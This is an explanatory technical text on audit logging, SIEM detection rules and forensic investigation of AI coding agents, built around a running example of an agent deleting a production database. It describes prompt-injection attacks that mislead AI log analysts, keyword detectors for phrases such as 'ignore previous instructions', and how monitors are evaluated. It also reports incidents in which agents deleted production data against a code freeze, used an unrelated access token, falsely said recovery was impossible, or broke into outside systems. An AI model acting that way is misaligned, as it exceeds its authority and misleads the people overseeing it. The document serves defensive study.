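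The SIEM's copy is good evidence against the intruder because the SIEM runs on a different machine, under different accounts, and received the entry before the takeover. The copy is much weaker evidence against the firm, whose administrators can usually delete rows or shorten the retention period. The customer could rely on it if an outside company ran the SIEM and the firm could not delete records from it. The copy would then serve much like an anchor, with the advantage that it includes the entries as well as the hashes.

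Neither arrangement helps if the harness never wrote the entry, because an exporter that reads the ledger will miss it too. If the exporter is part of the harness, the harness can also write a true entry to the ledger and withhold it from the SIEM, though the comparison of chain heads should catch that. The firm should run the exporter as a separate program. More importantly, it should send the database server's log to the SIEM without passing it through the agent's machine. The database server records the delete independently of the harness, so its log is often more useful than a perfect copy of entry 6.

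### What the major products export

Many firms use agents whose harness belongs to a vendor, and they can export only what the vendor gives them. The main products differ most in whether they include the text of prompts and replies:

| Log | Prompt and reply text | Usual retention | Proof of integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview | Message identifiers only | 180 days | None among the common fields |
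| OpenAI compliance logs | Included for Codex | 30 days | OpenAI calls the files immutable |
| AWS CloudTrail | Not included | 90 days in the console; longer in the customer's storage | Signed hourly digests |
| Google Cloud audit logs | Not included | 400 days for administrative changes, 30 for data access | No signed digests |

Microsoft automatically records each interaction with its Copilot assistants if the organisation has auditing on. The record lists the user, the agent and its version, the model, and each file or email that Copilot used, with the type of access and any policy that blocked it. It also has flags for jailbreak attempts in the user's prompt and hidden instructions in documents. These flags come from Microsoft's own detectors, so a missing flag doesn't mean that there was no attack. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the number of records.

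The Purview record contains only identifiers for the prompt and the reply, not their text. Microsoft says a separate Purview tool "attempts to retrieve" the text, which suggests that it sometimes fails. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that the logs now also cover administrators' changes to agents, such as publishing or removing one, and that an E5 licence extends retention to 365 days. An investigator could use those records to find out who deployed an agent and when.

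OpenAI delivers its logs as JSONL files, each covering a period of time, with what it calls "minutes-level latency". The logs for Codex, its coding agent, contain tool calls, prompts and responses, according to Elastic, and another category covers the runs, memory access and connector calls of workspace agents. Splunk's add-on offers only four categories, which don't include workspace agents, so an analyst may lack records that OpenAI provides. OpenAI's promise of immutability applies to how it stores the files, so the customer can't tell from it whether the firm has edited a copy it downloaded.

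Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs*, gives two reasons why these logs might not help in the running example. They are kept for only 30 days, so a firm that hadn't exported them by mid-December would have lost the record of 12 November. They also cover only developers who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT. A developer who used an API key would leave no record in them, and the exported files would not show that anything was missing.

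Anthropic offers a compliance interface to its enterprise customers, and Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry events to a collector the firm chooses. These events omit the text of user prompts by default. The harness on the developer's machine generates them, so they have the same weakness as any other harness log.

AWS and Google log calls to their cloud services, which helps when an agent acts through those services, but the default settings leave large gaps. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records calls to agents in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, only if the account holder turns on logging of data events. Google's data access logs are also off by default for most services. CloudTrail is the only log in the table with signatures that an outsider could check. It typically delivers its files about five minutes after a call, which, like OpenAI's delay of minutes, is soon enough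 for an investigation but too late to stop a deletion.

### Full content or pointers

The firm still has to decide whether to export everything the model read and wrote or short records with pointers to content it stores elsewhere.

Log export costs little for a single agent. He and Yu give typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte to ingest logs and $0.005 per gigabyte each time a query scans them. If an agent makes 100,000 model calls a month, short records of about 500 bytes per call total 50 megabytes and cost less than three cents to ingest. If each call resends 200 kilobytes of conversation, logging the full text produces 20 gigabytes, which costs at most $10 to ingest, plus ten cents for each query over the whole month. A thousand such agents would cost up to $10,000 a month before any queries, and commercial SIEMs often charge more per gigabyte than the services He and Yu priced.

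Limiting exposure is the stronger argument for pointers. Many analysts can search a SIEM, and its contents may persist in backups and other tools, where destroying a payload's key doesn't erase them. For production systems where sensitivity or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content externally and recording references to it, since the firm can then give fewer people access to the content. Each pointer should include the payload's hash, computed with a random value as in the ledger, so an investigator can tell whether the content has changed. The firm must keep the content at least as long as the pointer.

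However, if the exporter sends the arguments of `run_sql` only as a hash, no detection rule can tell `db-prod` from `db-test`. The best compromise is probably to export the few values that determine an action's effect in readable form and to use pointers for the rest. For entry 6, these values are the tool, the host, the type of command, the name of the database, the policy verdict and the lack of an approval. The exporter should send the type of command instead of the full SQL, because the SQL of another command might contain a shopper's phone number. The ticket and the configuration file can stay in encrypted storage.

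## Detecting problems from exported records

Once the host, the type of command and the policy verdict are in readable fields, the SIEM can search for dangerous combinations of them automatically. A detection rule is a stored query that raises an alert when records match it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARuleCon*, studied the rule languages of five SIEM products. The syntax varies widely, but the rules share the same parts: conditions on fields, a time window, a count with a threshold, optional context from other sources, and logic that an analyst can read. One of their examples detects password guessing:

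```
when    event type is "login failure"
group   by source address
within  30 minutes
alert   if the count is above 5
```

The threshold separates an attack from a few typing errors. Added context might be a list of addresses that attackers have used before. Small changes can ruin such a rule. When a language model translated a similar rule for another product, it left out the grouping by address. The new version counted failures across the whole company, so it would go off constantly at any large firm.

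The same pattern works for agents. For example, the SIEM could raise an alert when the policy check denies more than three calls from one session in ten minutes, because the agent may be rewording a command until the check allows it.

### Three rules for agent records

The running example calls for a rule about scope:

```
RULE wrong-scope
when    record type is "proposal" or "tool call"
and     command type is "drop", "truncate" or "delete all"
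and     server list says the host is "production"
and     task scope of the session is "test"
alert   critical, at the first match
```

A single matching record triggers this rule, so it needs no time window, but it does need to know the host's environment and the task's scope. The firm should look up the host in its own list of servers, because the agent may be wrong about which environment it is in. None of the Flight Recorder's eight fields holds the task scope, so the firm would have to add it at entry 1, preferably by having the developer choose it from a menu rather than having the model infer it from the ticket.

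Entries 1 to 3 don't match, because they contain only a request and two reads. Entry 4 meets every condition. Suppose the agent proposes the command at 14:03:17 and the harness runs it at 14:03:20. With a 30-second export batch, the entries reach the SIEM at 14:03:50, and a rule that runs every minute raises the alert at 14:04:00, 40 seconds after the delete in entry 6. Even if the harness sent entry 4 immediately, the alert would come at most three seconds before the delete.

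A late alert still gives the firm an hour to stop the agent and start restoring the database. Without it, the firm would first learn of the loss from its customer, because entry 8 reports to the developer that all is well. The firm should also put the same conditions in the policy check at entry 5, so that the SIEM rule is needed only when that check is faulty or switched off.

Another rule looks for signs of prompt injection, in which text from outside, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the agent follows:

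```
RULE transfer-after-untrusted
first   agent reads content from outside the firm
then    agent sends an email, an upload or a web request
        to a destination that is not on the approved list
same    session
within  30 minutes
alert   high
```

A rule that flags any session in which an agent reads a web page and then sends something within a set time will raise many false alarms, because many harmless sessions do the same. Requiring that the agent also read something confidential in between would remove many of these alarms. The time window is a weakness, because text planted in the page usually stays in the conversation, and an attacker loses little by telling the agent to wait until the window has passed. Extending the window to the whole session would be safer.

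The third rule compares two logs:

```
RULE no-matching-grant
when    record type is "tool call" and the action needs approval
search  authorization server's log for a grant with the same
        agent, action and target, issued before the call
wait    10 minutes for late records
alert   high, if the search finds nothing
```

The rule ignores the approval field in the agent's record, because the harness writes that field. It also has to wait before raising an alert, since a grant that hasn't arrived yet looks the same as one that never existed. If the firm required approval for production deletes, the rule would raise an alert about entry 6 at 14:13.

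### Joining agent records with other logs

Security software on laptops and servers records files, processes and network connections. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system for AI agents at Uber, built partly because such software shows that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt behind it. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a ticket, and the agent reads the user's SSH keys (login credentials for other machines) and makes a web request. Both actions are routine on developers' machines, and only the prompt shows that the task required neither.

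Other logs in turn fill gaps in the agent's record:

| Log | What it adds to entry 6 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Who started the session, in what role, and from which device |
| Network | Whether the machine connected to `db-prod`, and how much data left |
| Endpoint | Which process opened the connection |
| Database server | The command that arrived |

To join records from different logs reliably, the firm needs a correlation identifier, a value that appears in several logs for the same action. Many database servers let a program label its connection, so the harness could use the session's identifier as the label and the server could log it. Without a correlation identifier, analysts have to match records by time and host, which fails when two agents share a machine.

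Some links also disappear quickly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a program that looks for unapproved agents on workstations. The paper warns that its main tests favour the program because each scan runs seconds after the agent starts, while the computer still stores the server name the agent looked up. A SIEM that collects these details as they occur doesn't have to recover them later.

Joining logs by account works badly if the agent uses a person's account. Many existing rules detect signs of an outsider, such as failed logins, a new device, or a server that the account has never used. An agent with the developer's login works from the developer's machine, on servers the developer uses every week, so none of these rules would detect the deletion of `orders`. Rules that detect inhuman speed raise an alert for every busy agent, and if an analyst exempts the account to stop the alerts,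 the exemption also covers an intruder who steals the developer's password. If each agent has a separate account, the firm can write much tighter rules. For example, an agent that maintains test databases never needs to log in to `db-prod`, so a single login there is enough for an alert.

### How well detection works

Few ready-made detection rules are available for these records yet. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, notes that stock rule packs do not cover the logs of language-model applications. A community library has about 3,000 rules in Sigma, a format that works across SIEM products, but they cover sources such as Windows and CloudTrail.

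To generate rules automatically, Maiorano had a program attack a deliberately vulnerable chatbot and web shop. Each successful attack determined which of 23 rule templates to use. The first chatbot rules searched for phrases from well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, and matched none of 50 harmful prompts from an outside collection. After Maiorano added words such as "phishing" and patterns that pair a verb with a harmful object, the rules matched 30 of the 50 in a simple text search, but only 15 in a live SIEM, largely because the SIEM treated capital and lowercase letters as different. The SIEM also rejected a symbol that marks the edge of a word. After Maiorano removed it, all eight rules for web attacks loaded without errors but matched nothing. A firm should therefore replay a known bad record through every rule after installing it.

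These figures measure how well rules recognize harmful requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft. They are weak evidence of how well rules detect harmful actions, and the developer's request in the running example contains no suspicious words.

Two other systems use both rules and language models to examine what agents do. Uber's system collects prompts, reasoning and tool calls from developers' laptops. One model screens each session, and a stronger one investigates the suspicious ones, with access to the company's policies and the tools' source code. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which rules select risky actions and a model examines each one before it runs. Some rules look for sequences, such as a sensitive read followed by an outbound transfer.

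| System and test | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano, two prompt collections in a live SIEM | 15 of 50 and 7 of 50 | 2 of 26 harmless prompts |
| Li and colleagues, benchmark | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 harmless tasks |
| Li and colleagues, in use at Uber | Unknown | 49% of alerts |
| Zhang and colleagues, selected actions | 59 of 81 | 4 of 68 harmless runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | 66 of 81 | 8 of 68 harmless runs |

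The Uber deployment is the best field evidence. It has run for over ten months on more than 7,200 machines and handles over 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, mostly exposed passwords and keys, and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real but harmless, mainly caused by the company's own security testers, and identity data could filter out many of those. Nobody knows what share of real incidents the system missed, because measuring that would require examining the sessions that raised no alert.

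The system raised many false alarms in use, although it had raised none on the benchmark. Finding none in 260 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1.1%, which would be roughly 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. Real sessions are also messier, and Li and colleagues say that many of the false alarms came from long, complicated ones, such as those analysing large codebases.

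Rare incidents make this worse for any detector. If $p$ is the share of runs that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The selective version in Zhang and colleagues flags 72.8% of harmful runs ($d$) and 5.9% of harmless runs ($f$). If one run in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 runs produce about 7 real alerts and 590 false ones, so about 1.2% of alerts are real. The share was much higher in the test set because more than half of its runs were harmful.

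Their detection rate counts as detections the requests that the auditing model's provider refused because of harmful content. Fourteen of the 59 detections were based only on a refusal, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6%. Five of the misses occurred because the rules never selected the relevant action. In two of these, the record identified a mouse click only by the number of the item on the page, so no rule could have identified what the agent had clicked.

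In one of their simulations, which is close to the running example, a compromised agent tries to get another agent to destroy a data store by presenting the command as routine maintenance. The system flagged all ten attacks before the command ran and raised no alarm on ten harmless runs. But the rules selected nothing in those harmless runs, and the researchers leave legitimate sensitive operations to future work. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether the system can tell an authorized cleanup from a disastrous one, which is the hard part when a ticket does ask for a database to be emptied.

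No published study gives detection and false-alarm rates for rules like the three above when a SIEM runs them on tool calls from real agents. Before adopting them, a firm should run them on a few months of its own records and count the alerts.

### Keyword rules for prompt injection

The easiest detection rule to write searches prompts and tool results for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can avoid it by rewording the text, and honest users can trigger it. A prototype of Maiorano's revised rules flagged harmless prompts, including a question about the history of computer viruses and a request to explain phishing for staff training.

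A rule that catches only the best-known phrase, the command to ignore earlier instructions, may mostly catch attempts that would have failed anyway. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) planted instructions in synthetic security logs and had a model label each entry. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless, while false claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences. The paper tested only GPT-4o mini, which is now old.

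Pattern matching works when the target has a fixed form, as many passwords and access keys do. Uber's main system collects data once an hour, and exposed credentials had often left the company by then, so the team added a simple pattern check that runs before a prompt leaves the laptop. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%.

### When an AI analyst reads hostile text

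Security teams increasingly use language models to summarize logs and sort alerts, as Karanjai, Lu and colleagues note in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (2026). But outsiders choose much of the text in logs, such as the web address they request or the username they enter at login. An attacker can use these fields to write messages to the model that investigates the attack.

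*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that attackers can mislead agents that diagnose faults in computer systems by planting text in the logs. The simulated attacker had no inside knowledge and could use only the system's public interface. In 90% of 180 trials, the agent proposed the harmful repair that the attacker wanted. Blunt commands failed in a separate comparison, but plausible false explanations of the fault usually worked, and commercial detectors of prompt injection often missed them. The tests used GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1, which resisted more often, so current models may do better. The researchers expect AI agents that do security analysis to have the same weakness.

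Pandey and Bhujang found that summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. A corrupted summary often left out or played down the attack without calling the entry harmless, so a check for wrong labels would have missed it. Simple defences cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the AI agent goes into service, a program sends a marker through every public input it can find and records which log fields the marker appears in. The software then replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders before the agent reads them. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell, for example, that one visitor caused forty errors. People can still read the original logs. The defence stopped every attack in the tests. It can fail if the setup misses a field or if a log has no regular structure,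 and it doesn't cover other routes of attack, such as a malicious tool.

This works well for diagnosing faults because the agent rarely needs to know what visitors typed, but a security analyst often does. In the running example, replacing the ticket with a placeholder would keep out hostile text, but the AI analyst could no longer read that the ticket asked for the test database. The log format from He and Yu makes a similar trade-off by keeping free text outside the main records and leaving only a reference to it. They made 50 injection attempts against each version of their system, and none succeeded.

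Another approach limits what a misled AI analyst can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a process, and ordinary software writes the command. A second program screens the log text before the model reads it. The screening raised the share of hostile inputs caught from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines, but the median delay rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is acceptable for sorting alerts but too slow for stopping a command. The model can also still block the wrong address.

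A firm can gauge its exposure by checking which fields an outsider can fill and whether their contents reach its SIEM intact. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* describes this check on a production system. Whatever the result, an AI analyst shouldn't be able to close a critical alert without a person's agreement.

### What tamper evidence adds to detection

Signatures and hash chains don't protect an AI analyst from hostile text, because a signed record preserves the attacker's words exactly. They also don't detect bad behaviour, so all eight entries in the running example can pass every check while recording the destruction of a production database. Someone has to decide that such deletions are wrong and write a rule to detect them.

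Tamper evidence does give the firm better reason to trust the records that its rules search. If an intruder changes `db-prod` to `db-test` in the SIEM, a later search with the scope rule finds nothing, and only a failed hash check reveals the change. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter their records. Every hour, Uber's system reads files that the agents' software keeps on each laptop, so an agent or intruder may have up to an hour to edit them first. Sending signed entries as the harness writes them would eliminate most of that time, and alerts on gaps and broken chains would detect much of the remaining tampering.

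Rules that look for something missing depend most on complete records. If the SIEM has lost part of the authorization server's log, the approval rule will flag agents that had permission. He and Yu's system reports with every query whether the records for the queried period are complete, truncated, altered or interrupted by a gap. The approval rule should treat a missing grant as a violation only when the log is complete, and otherwise report the result as inconclusive.

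If the agent had opened its own connection to `db-prod` outside the harness, the scope rule would have had no entry to match. The firm therefore also needs a rule on the database server's log that raises an alert for any production delete that has neither a matching entry in an agent's ledger nor an approved request from a person.

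## Investigating an incident from the records

Suppose the firm has no such rule and learns of the loss at 15:05 on 12 November, when its customer complains. The two companies hire an outside investigator to establish what happened, why, and whether anyone authorized it.

### Preserving the records

To keep records from disappearing, the firm first suspends the agent without closing its session and switches off every job that deletes or redacts old entries, because some agents keep their logs for only a day. The investigator then starts copying, beginning with the accessible data that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this old rule of digital forensics to AI systems. The text assembled for the model's latest reply may exist only in memory, while files such as the model's weights last much longer.

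In the example, the investigator copies the configuration file quickly, even though it is on disk, because a developer may correct the host name within minutes of hearing about the deletion. The investigator also copies the ledger, the database server's log, version 14 of the cleanup rule and the ticket, and asks the model provider to keep its copies of the agent's requests and replies. For each item, the investigator notes who copied it, when, from which machine, and the hash of the copy. These notes begin the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has handled the evidence.

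Nobody should ask the agent for an explanation in its original session. The question would add text to the session and might trigger more tool calls, and the answer would be newly generated text rather than a memory of what happened at 14:03. An investigator who wants to question the model can use a copy of the transcript.

### Verifying the ledger and building a timeline

The investigator verifies the records before reading them, since even careful readers miss many falsified ones. To do this, the investigator recomputes the chain and compares the result with the head that the customer received at 15:00. Both are `16e4...`, so nobody has changed the eight entries since then.

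That leaves the 57 minutes before the anchor went out. The SIEM has a copy of entry 6 that arrived at 14:03:50 with the same hash, which narrows the gap for that entry to 30 seconds, provided the investigator trusts the firm's SIEM. The investigator then looks for a record of each event that the harness didn't write:

| Entry | Time | Event | Record from outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:31 | Developer makes the request | Identity log: a login from the developer's usual laptop at 13:47 |
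| 2 | 14:01:52 | Agent reads the ticket | Ticket system: the same text |
| 3 | 14:02:36 | Agent reads the configuration file | Version control: the hash matches the version of 29 October |
| 4 | 14:03:17 | Agent proposes the delete | Model provider's copy of the reply |
| 5 | 14:03:18 | Policy check allows it | None |
| 6 | 14:03:20 | Harness runs the delete | Database server: the same command at 14:03:10 |
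| 7 | 14:03:21 | Server reports success | Database server: command completed |
| 8 | 14:03:29 | Agent reports to the developer | Model provider's copy of the reply |

The database server's time for the delete is too early because its clock runs ten seconds slow. The investigator confirms this from a dozen earlier commands that appear in both logs. The investigator also has to search the server's log for commands from the agent's account that are missing from the ledger, and in this case finds none.

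### Establishing cause and authority

Version control shows that on 29 October a developer pointed the configuration file at `db-prod` to reproduce a fault and never changed it back. That explains where the agent got the host name.

To find out why the policy check let the command through, the investigator runs version 14 of the rule on the proposal from entry 4. It returns "allow", and returns "allow" again when the host is `db-test`, because the rule looks only at the type of command. Rerunning the rule is a good test because the policy check is ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same input. However, it shows only what the rule would have decided, not whether the harness consulted the rule at 14:03:18.

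The deletion therefore needed a stale file, a rule that ignored the host, and an agent account with permission to delete production databases. Fixing any one of these would have saved the orders.

Whether anyone authorized the deletion is a separate question. The developer had the right to ask for the test database to be emptied, and the ticket records that request. The authorization server's log is complete for the day and contains no grant for a delete on `db-prod`. So nobody had approved the command, although the agent had the technical permission to run it.

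The investigator should also report what remains unknown. The ledger doesn't show why the agent assumed the only host in the file was the test host. The only evidence that the policy check ran is the harness's own entry. The lack of other evidence matters a great deal if the customer's complaint is that the firm was still using a forbidden rule.

### Three possible verdicts

Suppose the firm had told its customers that a person approves every production delete. To check such a claim, Zhao first pins it down: which policy and version, which actions and dates, which records from which writers, and what rule will decide the outcome. The parties agree on all of this before anyone looks at the evidence. The claim might become "every delete that an agent ran on a production host in November fell within a grant that a person had approved beforehand". There are three possible verdicts:

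- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one genuine action within the claim broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action within the claim, and every one of them complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of the above. The auditor must name the record that would have settled it.

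Entry 6 and the complete log of grants are enough to contradict the firm's claim. Supporting the claim would have taken far more work, because the investigator would have had to account for every production delete in November.

Zhao works through an invented case about email. A firm claims that every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a grant, approved by a person beforehand, for that recipient and attachment. The verdict depends on what evidence survives:

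| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| Agent's log, authorization server and mail gateway agree on one email | That email complied, but the claim needs every other email matched too |
| The gateway delivered an email for which the agent logged only a click, and the complete server log has no grant | Contradicted |
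| The agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log verifies with three emails, but the gateway shows four from its account | Undecidable for the fourth, because someone else may have used the account |

Reporting a violation in the fourth row would be wrong, since a grant may have existed before the log was lost. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate fault. A dishonest firm could still lose its logs on purpose to get a result of "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the answer. A contract can settle this by making the loss of a required log a breach, whatever the log contained.

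The researchers haven't tested the method on real audits. A verdict also gives no information about intent, legal liability, or what the person who approved an action understood.

### What an agent leaves on a disk

Many investigators will have no ledger and will have to work from the computer on which an agent ran. Gruber and Hilgert studied what they could expect to find there if the agent was OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. They read its source code to learn where it might store data, then installed it on a virtual Linux machine. They imaged the disk before and after having the agent do one thing, and used forensic software to list every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps. After filtering out changes made by the operating system, they compared the remaining files with what they had asked the agent to do.

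They sort the evidence into five planes:

| Plane | Question | Example in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent think? | Reasoning text in the transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What was it, and what could it do? | Settings, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What did it know? | Memory files, user profile |
| Communication | Who said what to whom? | Messages and uploaded files |
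| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls, results, scheduled jobs |

Session transcripts were the richest source because they hold the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's reasoning. But a transcript contains more than the developer saw, so an investigator can't assume the developer knew about a command just because it appears there. Any reasoning in the transcript is only what the model provider chose to return, which for some leading models is a summary.

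OpenClaw doesn't save the full text it assembles for the model at each step, so some of the most useful evidence was missing. An investigator has to approximate that text from memory files and old configurations, which may have changed since.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action by its origin: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the origin is unclear. The delete at entry 6 belongs in the second group. Their catalogue covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, so the file locations will soon be out of date. The five planes should last longer, and they also fit the evidence earlier studies found in ChatGPT's mobile app and in AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

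### Why a replay is weak evidence

Giving the agent the same request again may not reproduce what it did, which makes it hard to test an explanation this way. Gruber and Hilgert tried to hold everything constant, but when they asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They identify three causes: the model's output is partly random, the text it receives varies slightly as memory files change, and outside services return different results at different times. Files written by ordinary software, such as settings and credentials, were the same each time.

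The database server's log is much better evidence of what happened on 12 November than a rerun of the eight-entry session. If the agent asks which host to use during a rerun, that doesn't show that it asked the first time, or that the ledger is false. If it deletes the database again, the rerun shows only that the model can do so. A hundred reruns would give an estimate of how often the agent deletes the database, which would help the firm decide what to fix.

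### What investigators can reach

The model provider, the firm and the customer would each investigate the same deletion with different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model around this difference, and set out what is feasible at each stage:

| Stage | Full access (white-box) | Partial access (grey-box) | Outside access (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and logs | Prompts, logs, tool calls and document stores | Inputs, outputs and timing |
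| Preservation | Hash and sign weights and datasets | Copy logs and stores before they change | Keep transcripts, times and the interface version |
| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training data, inspect the model's internals | Match logs, replay the parts within reach | Probe the model's behaviour or build a substitute |
| Reporting | Detailed causal findings | Probable causes | Low-confidence findings |

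The provider has full access to the model, the firm has partial access, and the customer starts with almost none. But once the customer has entries 4 to 7 and the database server's log, it can do much of what the firm can. It probably doesn't need the weights to investigate this deletion, since a stale file and a careless rule explain most of what happened. The provider's access might be decisive in the researchers' example, where a financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and poisoned training data is one possible cause.

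After the investigation, the firm may want to warn others. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that a security incident report describe the whole sequence of steps, the agent's memory reads and writes, its tools and their versions, how much autonomy it had, and any delegation to other agents. They focus on attacks but think the description of the agent could also be used for accidents. They note that nobody has settled whether reports should allow others to reproduce an incident or serve as evidence in a dispute. Use as evidence requires more detail about custody, and probably more confidential data than a firm would want to circulate.

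### Searching the entries

An investigator also has to find the few relevant entries among thousands. In the Flight Recorder's search test, 100% of the results from structured queries were relevant, compared with 1.3% and 7.7% for text searches. Bindschaedler and colleagues also found that text search failed completely to reconstruct the chain of causes behind a prompt injection.

The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they acknowledge that having independent investigators work on real incidents would be a better test. They also compared their recorder with plain JSON rather than a mature search tool. Still, the improvement came from the recorder's fields rather than its cryptography. In another scenario, a dispute between two organisations, even the plain log contained enough to resolve it, although a neutral party would have had to trust one side's copy.

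### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only an agent's output survives, for example in a report that someone pasted into an email. If several agents wrote parts of it, an investigator may want to know which agent wrote which part. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in the text. Each agent has a key that slightly shifts which words it favours. An auditor with a list of all the keys then works through the text in three steps:

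1. Compute a score $x_j(a)$ for how well each token (a word or part of a word) at position $j$ fits the key of agent $a$.
2. Average the scores over a sliding window of $w$ tokens:

$$\text{fit of agent } a \text{ from position } t = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \cdots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}$$

3. Find the points where the best-fitting agent changes, and assign the text between them to one agent.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) reports that a method for attributing tokens to agents was right for 82% to 87% of tokens in runs with four to six agents. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs, agent-level accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The alternatives reached at most 4.2%, but an investigator can't blame an agent using evidence that is wrong more than three quarters of the time.

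The method works only if the firm gave every agent a key before the incident and the agents used their keys. It can't show whether an action complied with a policy, and it can't repair a falsified record. It would also be of little use for entry 6, because `DROP DATABASE orders` leaves almost no room for the word choices that carry a signature. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a signature in the model's text is largely lost when software turns the text into tool calls.

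### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying the product. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change the system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. In his next post, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all.

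Lemkin also asked the agent to explain its actions. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These widely reported answers are weak evidence, because nobody could check whether the agent had panicked, and Lemkin had already found that it was wrong about the rollback.

The basic facts of the Replit incident didn't depend on an unaltered log. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted that the agent had deleted production data, and the database and the attempt to restore it showed what was lost and what could be recovered. An environment field and a recorded policy decision would have helped more than proof that the log was unaltered, because they could show whether any software had enforced the freeze or whether it existed only as an instruction to the model. Masad's response included automatically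 separating development and production databases, which suggests that this separation was the missing control.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file, then used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

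Railway's write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same command, so the two companies agreed on what had happened. The command's exact arguments mattered most because they identified the volume. Railway's interface handled the request as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script. A log of valid requests from that token might not have shown that an agent was responsible, but a separate user account for the agent would have.

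The companies disagreed about permissions. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that its token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A record of the token's scope and the text on the screen when Crane created it would settle more of this dispute than a perfect record of the agent's actions.

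Crane also believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, although the company had other copies offsite. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. An effects field that stored what the interface showed would have wrongly recorded the backups as unavailable.

The agent produced a "confession" here too, writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This account may be right, but the agent wrote it after Crane had told it about the loss. Reasoning recorded before the command would be better evidence of what the agent had assumed.

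### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic, by contrast, found incidents in its own records. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without the transcripts the incidents might never have been discovered.

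In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the first report twice. The first search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. SecurityWeek also reported the omission. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search lacked a complete list of the runs it should have covered, and valid signatures on the missed transcripts would not have revealed this. If the count of runs had been anchored, outsiders could have compared it with the number searched.

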